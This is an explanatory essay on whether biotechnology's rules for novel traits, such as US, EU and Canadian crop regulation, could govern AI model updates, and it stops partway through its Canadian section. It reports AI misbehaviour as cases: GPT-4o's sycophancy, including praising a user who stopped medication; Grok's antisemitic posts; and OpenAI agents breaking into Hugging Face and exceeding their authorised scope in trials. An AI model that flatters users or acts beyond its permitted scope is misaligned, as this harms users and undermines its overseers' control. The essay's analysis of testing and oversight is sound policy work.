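# Whether Biotechnology's Rules for Novel Traits Can Govern AI Model Updates

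## What is a model update, and why can its abilities stay hidden until after release?

A model update is any change a developer makes, after release, to an AI model or to the resources it can use. It may involve further training, new instructions, new tools or more computation for each answer. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, update their products throughout the year, and some updates introduce abilities or faults that nobody at the company noticed beforehand. Biotechnology regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s, because plant breeders and genetic engineers cannot foresee every effect of altering an organism. Their rules determine which new organisms need review, what to compare them with, and what the maker must do if problems appear later. Whether such rules could govern AI depends partly on what an update is and how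 its effects go unnoticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better handling of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" in how the model responds. Users found that the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, the model answered "I am so proud of you". CNN reported the exchange, which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, cites in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*.

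OpenAI's early explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail. After a model's first large training run, OpenAI trains it again on examples of good responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which concerned memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

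The combined model then passed its tests. It did well on OpenAI's standard questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of everyone else. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

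The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking with each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they objected to its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model.

Over the next two days the company monitored early usage and users' complaints, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions to soften the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and outsiders can do little to check the details of the training, but a company has no obvious reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers. OpenAI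 concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a release.

### What an update can change

A model such as GPT‑4o consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a long first training run, the developer's computers adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well. Post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning just described, then shapes its behaviour and skills. Engineers do not write the rules by which the model answers, and they cannot yet tell from the numbers what it will do in a given case, so they mostly find out by running it.

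The product people use has other parts too. Developers add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. They also connect the model to tools such as web search and set how long it may reason before answering. An update can change any of these.

Further training changes the parameters themselves. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT‑4o in its first year, each combining many small adjustments. Even the developer may struggle to describe the result. When OpenAI updated GPT‑4o in August 2024, it reported that users tended to prefer the new version, but said that how exactly the responses differed was still a research question.

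A few lines of new instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its parameters. In January 2026 OpenAI made one of its models more conversational by rewriting the system prompt. An earlier change to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had worse results. Over the July 4 weekend of 2025 xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also attributed the posts to instructions, but its explanation was somewhat different. It said that a software change on 7 July had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

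New tools extend what a model can do, whether or not its parameters change. In September 2026 OpenAI added a plugin for analysing a company's connected business data, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of those notes, describes a wallet, introduced in November, that lets OpenAI's personal agents pay for goods if the user approves each purchase.

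A developer can also let the same model compute for longer. OpenAI's o3‑pro, released in June 2025, was the existing model o3 with more time to think. Expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category tested. For safety information, OpenAI referred readers to the document it had already published for o3, explaining that the underlying model was the same. Developers can also change thinking time by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT‑5.2's thinking time at two levels and unintentionally shortened it at a third. It corrected the error on 4 February.

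Finally, a developer may replace the model with a successor. OpenAI withdrew its GPT‑5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after their launch, and conversations begun with them continued automatically with newer models. Users would find it hard to tell such a replacement from an update. AI laws have their own ways of distinguishing a modified model from a new one.

### How many updates, and of what sort

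The Future Society tried to measure what updates do. It collected 143 changelogs, the public notes in which developers list their changes, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types. Among the kinds of change it discusses are:

- greater capability, such as longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet;
- new features, such as web search in Mistral's chatbot;
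- extension to new platforms, such as Google's Gemini app on iPhones;
- minor gains in performance and changes to developers' tools;
- improvements to safety.

It then mapped each type to the sources of "systemic risk" that the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice describe. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

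By this method The Future Society found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The updated models had also improved measurably since their first release. Their accuracy rose by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. (Neither of the two shares corresponds to a whole number of changelogs out of 143, so the researchers probably counted several changes within some of them.)

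The 61.1% figure comes from classifying what developers wrote about their updates, so it counts updates that could matter, not updates that did harm. It may include the release of an existing app on another make of phone. Changelogs can also understate an update's importance. OpenAI admitted that its notes for April 2025 gave too little information, and a reader classifying that update from the notes would be unlikely to have marked it as dangerous. The benchmark gains are stronger evidence because they show that a model can become considerably more capable while keeping the same name.

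The data are also old. They end in January 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were still a recent development. By April of that year, developers were changing their models' weights "on a near-weekly basis", according to Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Releases of whole new models have since become more frequent. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counts 8 flagship models from seven large developers in 2023 (from March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. This is one writer's tally and excludes anything smaller than a flagship.

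OpenAI's recent releases show the pace of model updates. GPT‑5 came out in August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's chronology, and GPT‑5.6 Sol in July 2026. GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna came next, followed by GPT‑6.1 Sol on 29 September and, according to *Versjonsmerknader*, OpenAI's Norwegian release notes, GPT‑6.1 Terra on 26 October. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, says that a yearly edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, can no longer keep up. It adds that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier are "now footnotes in product updates".

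### Why testing misses things

Developers test their models before release, but the 2026 edition of the same review warns that these tests do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. This happens for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

A test scores performance on a set of tasks, so it misses changes that its designers didn't think to measure. Sycophancy in GPT‑4o went unmeasured for this reason. In another case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT‑5.1 onwards. Use of "goblin" rose 175% after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the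 company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rest appeared in other modes because later training had spread the habit. No test score fell and no training measurement jumped, so OpenAI had nothing that pointed to a particular change, and reports from employees raised the concern. The goblins were harmless, but a reward meant for one optional personality had changed behaviour across the product, and researchers have found that narrow training can have much worse side effects.

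Sometimes a test that would reveal a change in a model's abilities exists, but the developer doesn't run it before release. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had tested the line internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the tests it ran. After users complained of worse results, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models, Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

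In other cases, developers learn what to test for from an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation to check whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, went past its authorised target in 48% of trials, and the newer GPT‑6 Astra in 0%. Because those safeguards were missing, the 48% figure is a poor guide to what customers would have encountered. Still, a tendency that appears in almost half of trials is not subtle, and OpenAI made this measurement of it only after the break-in.

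Tests can also understate a model's abilities because the testers do not get the best out of it. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, extra computation or additional training. A test result is a lower bound, because a more skilful or patient tester might get the model to succeed at a task it failed. In the o3‑pro release, for example, the same parameters gave better answers when the model ran for longer. Anthropic likewise says that more thinking generally improves output, and it sells several levels of thinking. If a developer tests a model at one level and later sells a higher one, it has not measured the model's abilities at the higher level.

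What a model can do also depends on the context testers supply. In the same investigation, Anthropic gave its automatic code reviewer a faulty change that had slipped through in March. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug once engineers had supplied all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic responded by giving its reviewer access to more code. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (barnoldlaw, 2026), states that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including the use of more computation. If so, the gap between what a model shows in its first tests and what people later get from it will tend to widen. The cases given here establish that abilities vary with effort, but they concern the quality of ordinary work, and none involves a dangerous ability that surfaced in this way.

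People also use models in combinations that no tester tried. One example is the bug that Anthropic's reviewer missed. When a programmer came back to Claude Code after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save cost, but it kept clearing it at every turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and machines, several layers of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug arose from the interaction of three components and appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the engineers looking for it, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

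That happened within one company's own product, but outside businesses also connect models to their own data and software, and the developer cannot test every combination. OpenAI saw signs that users' saved memories made GPT‑4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. Performance also depends on the software through which a model works. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the new model and an update to the software it uses to operate a computer together made tasks on one benchmark 1.9 times faster. Testing the new model with the old software would have shown a smaller speedup.

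Some behaviour is too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and testers hold 10,000. The chance that they never see it is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. If 500 million people then hold one conversation each in the first week after release, the fault occurs about 5,000 times. More testing helps, but a developer would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, and someone would still have to recognise it.

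Watching the product in use is often the only practical way to find faults of this kind. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an o4‑mini update meant to improve the length of responses, less than a week after deploying it, after the company's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Monitoring is slower when the signs of a fault are faint. Anthropic began to look into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first could hardly tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Three changes, one of them the idle-session bug, were affecting different groups of users at different times, and the company did not finish correcting them until 20 April.

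GPT‑4o's flattery was more common than these faults. Ordinary users encountered it within two days, and some testers had sensed it before launch, so a larger trial with the same measurements might well have produced the same favourable results.

### Genes, traits and the ways of changing them

Plant breeders also work with plants whose inner workings they only partly understand. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein or some other working molecule. A trait is an observable characteristic of an organism, such as its height or its tolerance of a herbicide. The relationship between genes and traits is seldom simple, because one gene may influence several traits, many genes may shape a single trait, and soil and weather also affect the outcome.

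Conventional breeders cross two plants and keep the offspring with the qualities they want. Each cross reshuffles thousands of genes, and unwanted genes often come along with the useful ones, so breeders may spend years on further crosses to remove them. Mutagenesis is a cruder method in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that damage DNA at random, grow large numbers of plants, and look for the few in which the damage produced a useful trait.

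Genetic engineers choose the genes they work on. In gene insertion, they add a gene to the plant's DNA, often one from another species. With older techniques, they cannot choose where it lands, and it may disrupt a gene already there. Gene editing, for which CRISPR is the best-known tool, cuts the DNA at a chosen sequence, and the cell leaves a small change when it repairs the cut. The tool sometimes cuts similar sequences elsewhere. With either method, developers still have to grow and examine the plants to learn what they have made.

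Ball writes that even current AI models are more like biological systems in their complexity than like deterministic software. In both biotechnology and AI, a small internal change can have effects that its maker did not predict and discovers by observing the finished product. A reward for one personality put goblins into the others, much as altering one gene can affect several traits. The April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial and produced a result that nobody wanted, as a cross between two good plants sometimes does. Rules written for crops may still not suit AI, because the timing is very different. A new crop variety goes through seasons of field trials and reaches farms over years, while OpenAI rolled out its update to ChatGPT's users in two days and withdrew it in about one.

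## Should review depend on how an organism was made or on what it is?

Regulators cannot examine every new plant, so they need a trigger, a rule for choosing which plants to review before anyone may grow or sell them. A process trigger requires review because of how a plant was made, such as by inserting a gene from another species. A product trigger requires review because of the plant's characteristics, such as a toxin in its leaves. The choice can greatly affect the cost and time needed to bring a crop to market. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* (Vengadesen, Abdul Aziz and Jones, 2025) cites an estimate that a gene-edited crop costs about $24.5 million and takes up to 14 years to reach the market if the law treats it as a genetically modified organism (GMO), compared with about $10.5 million and less than five years if the law treats it as conventionally bred.

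### The case for each trigger

The argument for a product trigger is that the method of making a plant does not determine how dangerous it is. McHughen (2016), in *A critical assessment of regulatory triggers for products of biotechnology*, gives the example of purple loosestrife, an ornamental that gardeners brought to North America and that became a major invasive weed. Nobody had engineered it or even bred it, so no process trigger would have sent it to review. Two methods may also produce nearly identical plants, which pose nearly the same threat. If a law requires review for only one of them, the public is still exposed to the risk from the other.

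McHughen also sees an enforcement problem. If neither method leaves a trace in the plant, a regulator cannot prove which one the developer used. New methods also keep appearing, and officials must work out whether the law covers each one.

He also argues that if genetic engineering were dangerous in itself, for example by making DNA unstable, the danger would show up in engineered bacteria as clearly as in engineered crops. Scientists could then test the method once on simple organisms, and reviewing every product separately would make no sense. This argument is weaker than the others, because a method may work well in most cases but occasionally disrupt an important gene, and tests on bacteria would not reveal which crops were affected. But the same is true of mutagenesis with radiation or chemicals, which most countries let breeders use without any such review, so this objection does not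 justify singling out genetic engineering.

Rules with a product trigger can still be strict. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* points out that a government could require more or fewer tests under either system, as long as the requirements depend on the plant's traits.

Supporters of a process trigger argue that people have crossed plants for thousands of years and have some idea of what can go wrong, whereas a new method has no such history. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* (Eckerstorfer, Engelhard and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reasoning behind laws with this trigger, which is that genetic engineering can make a wider range of changes than breeding and that scientists know too little about how the resulting organisms will interact with their surroundings.

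A process trigger is also easier to apply. A developer knows whether it inserted a gene, but deciding whether a trait is new or hazardous takes judgement. AI rules based on the amount of computation used in training have the same advantage. A process trigger also catches dangers that a list of hazardous traits misses because nobody thought to include them. Sycophancy got past OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 because the tests did not cover it.

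A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made this case most carefully in a 2002 study, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited in its *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) on American crop rules. The committee found that genetic engineering presents "no new categories of risk compared to conventional breeding". It still called the method "both a useful and justifiable regulatory trigger", because it saw no scientific basis for exempting any engineered crop before someone had examined the trait, the plant and the environment together. On this view, the use of genetic engineering is a reason to review a crop, but not evidence that the crop is dangerous. The committee expected most engineered organisms to pose no significant risk to the environment.

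### From Asilomar to the Coordinated Framework

The first controls on genetic engineering covered the method because there were no products yet. When scientists learned to combine DNA from different species in the early 1970s, some proposed pausing the work because they feared that dangerous sequences might infect laboratory staff. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on ways to contain the organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, then issued guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. Kuzma (2022), in *Governance of Gene-edited Plants*, argues that the organisers deliberately kept the meeting narrow by leaving out critics and the general public. One organiser later explained that they had hoped to avoid government rules that would be too rigid and too hard to reverse. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation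 of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, trace today's process triggers to the NIH guidelines, which in their account grew into long and expensive reviews of farm products.

The guidelines were no longer enough when researchers wanted to work outdoors. In the early 1980s, NIH approved a field test of "Ice Minus", a modified bacterium meant to protect strawberry plants from frost. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued in 1983, and an appeals court agreed that NIH had not properly considered the environment. Congress held hearings, and the White House set up a working group to write a national policy.

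The Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology of 1986 created no new law and divided oversight among three existing agencies. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) protects plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, including those that plants produce themselves, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees food safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle of the framework is to regulate products by their characteristics and risks, regardless of the process that produced them. In a 1989 report on field tests, the US National Research Council likewise recommended judging the modified plant rather than the technique. It also described plants from conventional breeding as "manageable by accepted standards", a judgement that later caused USDA considerable trouble.

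In practice, USDA used something close to a process trigger. Its authority covered plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. Under its 1987 rules, an engineered plant needed a permit if any plant pest had contributed to making it. At the time, most genetic engineers carried new genes into crops with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant disease and naturally inserts its own DNA into plants, so most engineered crops came under the rules. A developer could avoid the rules by shooting a similar gene into the plant on tiny particles.

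Gene editing widened the gap. Between 2011 and May 2018, developers sent USDA more than 30 inquiries about plants made by newer methods, including 16 about gene-edited plants. Eckerstorfer and colleagues found that USDA had claimed authority over only one plant, an apple whose makers had used *Agrobacterium* to add a gene for resistance to scab, a fungal disease.

### Europe's exemption for mutagenesis

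The European Community chose a process trigger in its first directive on releasing GMOs, in 1990, and the EU kept it in the replacement, Directive 2001/18. That directive defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that "does not occur naturally" through mating or the reshuffling of DNA. McHughen objects that nobody can prove that a change never occurs in nature. Researchers reported in 2015 that cultivated sweet potatoes carry *Agrobacterium* genes, which the bacterium inserted thousands of years ago without human help.

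Taken literally, the definition would also cover many ordinary crops, because breeders had long used mutagenesis. The 2001 directive therefore exempts mutagenesis, on the grounds that some techniques have been in ordinary use for years and have "a long safety record".

The wording left the legal status of gene editing unclear, since editing also causes mutations. Authorities in several member states, including Germany and Sweden, decided that certain edited oilseed rape plants were not GMOs because the changes in the finished plants could have occurred naturally. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, brought a case that reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 25 July 2018. The court upheld the exemption for the older methods but refused to extend it to methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. It reasoned that the risks of the new methods might prove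 similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that a general exemption would conflict with the EU's precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before the science is settled.

The court compared the methods' histories of use, not the plants themselves. As a result, two plants with identical DNA could be regulated very differently in Europe. The one from irradiated seed could be sold like any other new variety, while the edited one needed authorisation as a GMO.

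### The SECURE rule and its defeat in court

USDA spent 16 years trying to replace its 1987 rules. A 2000 law had widened its power over noxious weeds, which include plants that harm livestock, public health or the environment as well as crops. In 2008 and 2017, USDA proposed making weed risk a reason to review an engineered plant. In the 2017 proposal, it warned that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if no plant pest was involved in making them. It withdrew both proposals, the first after receiving more than 88,000 comments.

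In May 2020 USDA issued the SECURE rule, which based review more on a plant's traits. It still applied only to engineered plants, but many of those no longer needed review. The rule exempted a plant if conventional breeding could have produced the same change. It also exempted any combination of plant, trait and "mechanism of action" that USDA had already found not to pose a plant-pest risk. The mechanism of action is the biochemical process by which the genetic material produces the trait. Developers could decide for themselves whether they qualified for an exemption, without having to ask USDA to confirm it. Other plants went through a new status review, which took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight".

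Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California vacated the rule. In such a case, an American judge decides whether the agency considered the evidence in front of it and explained its choice, not which policy is best. Donato found that USDA had failed this test on two points.

The first was USDA's handling of weed risk. For more than a decade, USDA had described gaps in its control of weedy engineered plants, and government auditors had twice urged it to close them. In the final rule, USDA left out weed risk as a trigger for review and stated that the existing regulations had "functioned well over the years", without discussing any of the earlier concerns. Donato accepted that the law let USDA decide how to use its power over weeds, but found that it had to give reasons for its decision.

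The second was the exemption for changes that breeding could have made. Relying on the 1989 report, USDA had argued that such plants were safe enough because conventionally bred plants were. But the 2002 study, which was also in its files, had concluded that the assumption of acceptable risk for all conventionally bred crops was "not scientifically justified", and USDA did not mention this conflict in the rule.

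Donato accepted USDA's reasons for exempting traits it had already reviewed. The plaintiffs cited the same 2002 study against this exemption, but here USDA had acknowledged the study and used 30 years of its own assessments to explain why it disagreed. The court struck down the exemption with the rest of the rule only because USDA had not shown how to remove the weed error and keep the remainder. The judgment therefore counts more heavily against using conventional breeding as the standard of safety without defending that standard, and it does not reject product triggers as such.

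The ruling brought back the pre-2020 rules but did not undo what developers had already done under SECURE. By then, USDA had exempted at least 99 plants.

USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (15 May 2026) asked the public whether the department should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms at all. It reported that decades of reviews had not revealed "a materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants and microorganisms. That is substantial evidence, since USDA has examined these organisms one by one since the 1980s. But the reviews concerned plant-pest risk, not food safety, and most of the plants were ordinary farm crops. USDA wrote in 2017 that developers were engineering a greater variety of traits and working more often with plants that were already weedy. Experience with maize and soybeans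 is less informative about these traits and plants. USDA also needed a process trigger to collect this record, because many of the plants would otherwise never have come to it for review.

USDA is planning changes before these questions are answered. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that USDA intended to publish an interim rule that year, with exemptions or simpler procedures for some low-risk plants and microorganisms.

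### Europe's two categories

The EU has also moved away from its old position. Its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026/1388) entered into force on 16 July 2026, and most of it applies from July 2028. One reason for the change was the enforcement problem McHughen had described. European laboratories reported in 2023 that they could not distinguish an edited plant from a bred one with the same DNA sequence.

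The regulation covers plants made by two methods. Targeted mutagenesis changes the plant's DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, meaning from the same species or from others that breeders can cross with it. Plants with genes from outside that pool remain under the old GMO law. Plants in category 1 are exempt from that law, and those in category 2 still need authorisation, although the amount of safety data required varies with the plant. To enter category 1, a plant must meet the criteria of equivalence in Annex I:

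- **Targeted mutagenesis:** each change may replace or insert no more than 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or may delete any number. A sequence that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes, not counting those in its non-coding parts.
- **Cisgenesis:** the developer may insert a continuous stretch of DNA from the gene pool, exchange one for part of the plant's own DNA, or turn round or move a stretch that the plant already has. The change must not interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
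- **Total:** the plant may have at most 20 changes of all kinds for each copy of its genome. Bread wheat has six copies, so it may have three times as many changes as a plant with two.

A plant that passes still falls into category 2 if its developer meant it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops can lead farmers to spray more and can encourage resistant weeds. The regulation states that these effects can occur whatever the breeding method, yet it restricts only the edited plants.

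Officials have 30 working days to check whether a plant meets the criteria. They compare its DNA with the list and need no results from field trials. Under the regulation, the check "does not involve any risk assessment". A category 1 plant needs a new check if a developer edits it again, but its offspring from ordinary crossing do not.

The first scientific objection is that the numerical limits measure the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its effect. Disabling *mlo* genes makes some crops resistant to a fungal disease but may also impair the genes' other functions in the plant. A deletion of this kind can satisfy Annex I however large it is. In 2019, Eckerstorfer and colleagues made a similar objection to rules in Argentina and Brazil and a proposal in Australia, which sorted edited plants by type of edit. They wrote that the purpose of those rules was mostly legal certainty and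 that the dividing lines did not separate higher risks from lower ones. The exact limits also look like conventions, since the Philippines exempts insertions of up to 19 nucleotides and the EU exempts up to 20.

Another difficulty is that the criteria treat changes largely one at a time. Each of 20 small changes might arise by chance in nature, but a breeder relying on chance would hardly ever find all 20 in the same plant. Newer editing tools can make many changes at once. Editing tools also sometimes make stray cuts, which are a concern, although breeding and radiation cause unintended changes too.

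Finally, equivalence to conventional plants is reassuring only if conventional plants are safe enough, an assumption the 2002 committee rejected. The EU defends its choice in more detail than USDA did. The regulation cites evidence that the permitted types of change occur in nature and in breeding. To change the criteria, the European Commission must first publish a report showing that the plants would remain similar in potential risk. Other laws still apply. For example, a category 1 food with a significantly changed composition needs a risk assessment as a novel food. The objections to small edits apply equally to radiation breeding, which Europe has exempted for decades, so anyone who finds Annex I too lax for those reasons should also want more review of conventional crops.

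### How real laws mix the triggers

None of these laws relies on a single trigger. Each law discussed below covers plants because of how they were made, then exempts some of them on other grounds.

| Law | What brings a plant under the law | What can release it |
|---|---|---|
| US rules from before 2020, in force again since December 2024 | Genetic engineering that involves a plant pest | A petition showing that the plant poses no plant-pest risk |
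| US SECURE rule, 2020–2024 | Genetic engineering | A change that breeding could have made, or a trait and mechanism already reviewed in that plant |
| EU Directive 2001/18 | Genetic alteration that does not occur naturally | Use of an older mutagenesis method with a long safety record |
| EU Regulation 2026/1388 | Targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis | Changes within the limits of Annex I, without an excluded trait |
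| Argentina's biosafety rules | Modern biotechnology | Absence of foreign DNA from the finished plant |

Observers disagree about whether American policy is based on products or on process. The Congressional Research Service says products, while McHughen says process and groups the policy with the EU's. Eckerstorfer and colleagues call the American trigger for review product-oriented but say it often works as a process trigger in practice.

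Their study compared the laws of the EU and nine countries, including Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States. The researchers, from environmental agencies in Austria and Germany, read the published analyses and then interviewed regulators and risk assessors, who spoke in a personal capacity. They found that what triggers a review makes little difference once it begins. Regulators in every system examine the particular plant, its new traits and its surroundings, and also consider how the developer made it. McHughen, a critic of European policy, concedes that Europe's assessments are rigorous once they start.

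Eckerstorfer and colleagues concluded that neither trigger is better in general, and that the details of the definitions and exemptions matter more than the choice between them. A product trigger can cover new methods without a change in the law, and it can treat similar plants alike. The study's main example of this consistency was Canada, which reviews plants for novel traits however they were made. But officials must determine the status of each plant separately under a product trigger, which the interviewees considered laborious. A process trigger gives a quick answer for classic GMOs and tends to come with a single responsible authority. But when a new method appears, the law may leave a gap or lead to years of litigation, as it did in Europe.

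McHughen reaches the opposite conclusion because he applies a different test, which is whether a trigger directs officials' limited time to the most dangerous plants. A process trigger fails that test almost by definition, since it ignores every plant that nobody engineered. Eckerstorfer and colleagues also weigh other factors, such as how predictable and workable a law is. Neither work counts the harm that occurred under each system, so neither can show that one system has kept people or the environment safer. McHughen's criticism of process triggers is persuasive for known hazards but less so for unknown ones, since a regulator cannot rank dangers it has not yet recognised.

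### Public disclosure

An exemption may also mean that nobody outside the company learns that the plant exists. Kuzma studied 45 years of American policy and found that the rules usually changed after public controversy. Campaigners went to court or to the press, and officials responded. In the Ice Minus case, for example, campaigners could challenge the field test because they knew that NIH had approved it.

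When Kuzma wrote, the SECURE rule let developers sell exempt gene-edited crops without telling the public. She argues that this weakens public trust and makes it harder for the rules to adapt, because people cannot protest about a problem, or trace its cause, if they don't know which crops are involved. She bases this prediction on past events and presents it as a hypothesis. If an exempt plant later causes trouble, it may be hard to find, and comparisons of risk leave out this drawback of exemptions.

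A public register would address much of this at little cost to developers. Eckerstorfer and colleagues propose an international register of all biotechnology products in commercial farming, and they note that even some experts who want less regulation in the United States support a register. The European Union has adopted a version of the idea. Category 1 plants will appear in a public database that lists their traits and the techniques used to produce them. Their seed must be labelled "NGT-1", though food made from them does not need the label.

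## How does Canada regulate plants with novel traits?

Canadian regulators review a plant because of its traits, regardless of whether a breeder crossed, irradiated or engineered it. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) decides whether livestock may eat the plant and, under rules in force since December 1996, whether farmers may grow it. Health Canada, the federal health department, reviews it as human food under regulations made in 1999.

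### What counts as novel

Justice Canada publishes the Seeds Regulations, which define a novel trait in two parts. Someone must have intentionally selected, created or introduced the trait through a specific genetic change. The trait must also not be "substantially equivalent", in its use and safety, to any characteristic of the same species already in cultivation in Canada. In Directive 2009-09, a guide for developers, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2009) turned this into a practical test. A plant needs authorisation if:

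- the trait is new to cultivated populations of that species in Canada; and
- the plant could have a significant negative effect on the environment.

A plant that meets only one of these conditions does not need review.

A trait is new if it entered Canadian cultivation after December 1996 and the CFIA has not already authorised it in that species. A trait revived from a heritage variety is not new, but one that comes from a chance mutation or a cross with a wild relative can be.

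The developer judges the plant's environmental effect by comparing it with a suitable Canadian line of the same crop, called the comparator. The comparison covers five risks: that the plant will become a weed, pass genes to related plants with harmful results, harbour pests or diseases, harm other organisms (including people who work with it), or damage biodiversity in some other way. If the plant differs from the comparator on any of these risks, the developer must contact the CFIA.

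Traits that vary by degree are harder to classify. The CFIA declined to set a general threshold, because a 20% rise in yield might have no environmental effect while a 20% rise in herbicide tolerance might call for special management. Three papers nevertheless report a rule of thumb for how much a trait must differ from a conventional variety to count as novel. *Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market* puts the difference at about 20%, *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops* at 20–30%, and *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* at 25–30%. The 2009 directive contains no such threshold.

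### Who decides

The developer decides whether a plant is novel. A breeder, company or importer that is confident a plant does not differ significantly from its comparator on any of the five points does not have to contact the CFIA. The agency advises developers to keep their data on file, and it can demand a scientific justification at any time. A developer who is unsure can ask for a written opinion and appeal it. Health Canada offers a similar service for foods and replies within 60 days, according to its *Novel foods* page on novelty determinations.

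Under this arrangement, officials do not have to examine every new variety of wheat, but the CFIA cannot question a developer's judgement about a plant it does not know about.

### From the greenhouse to the farm

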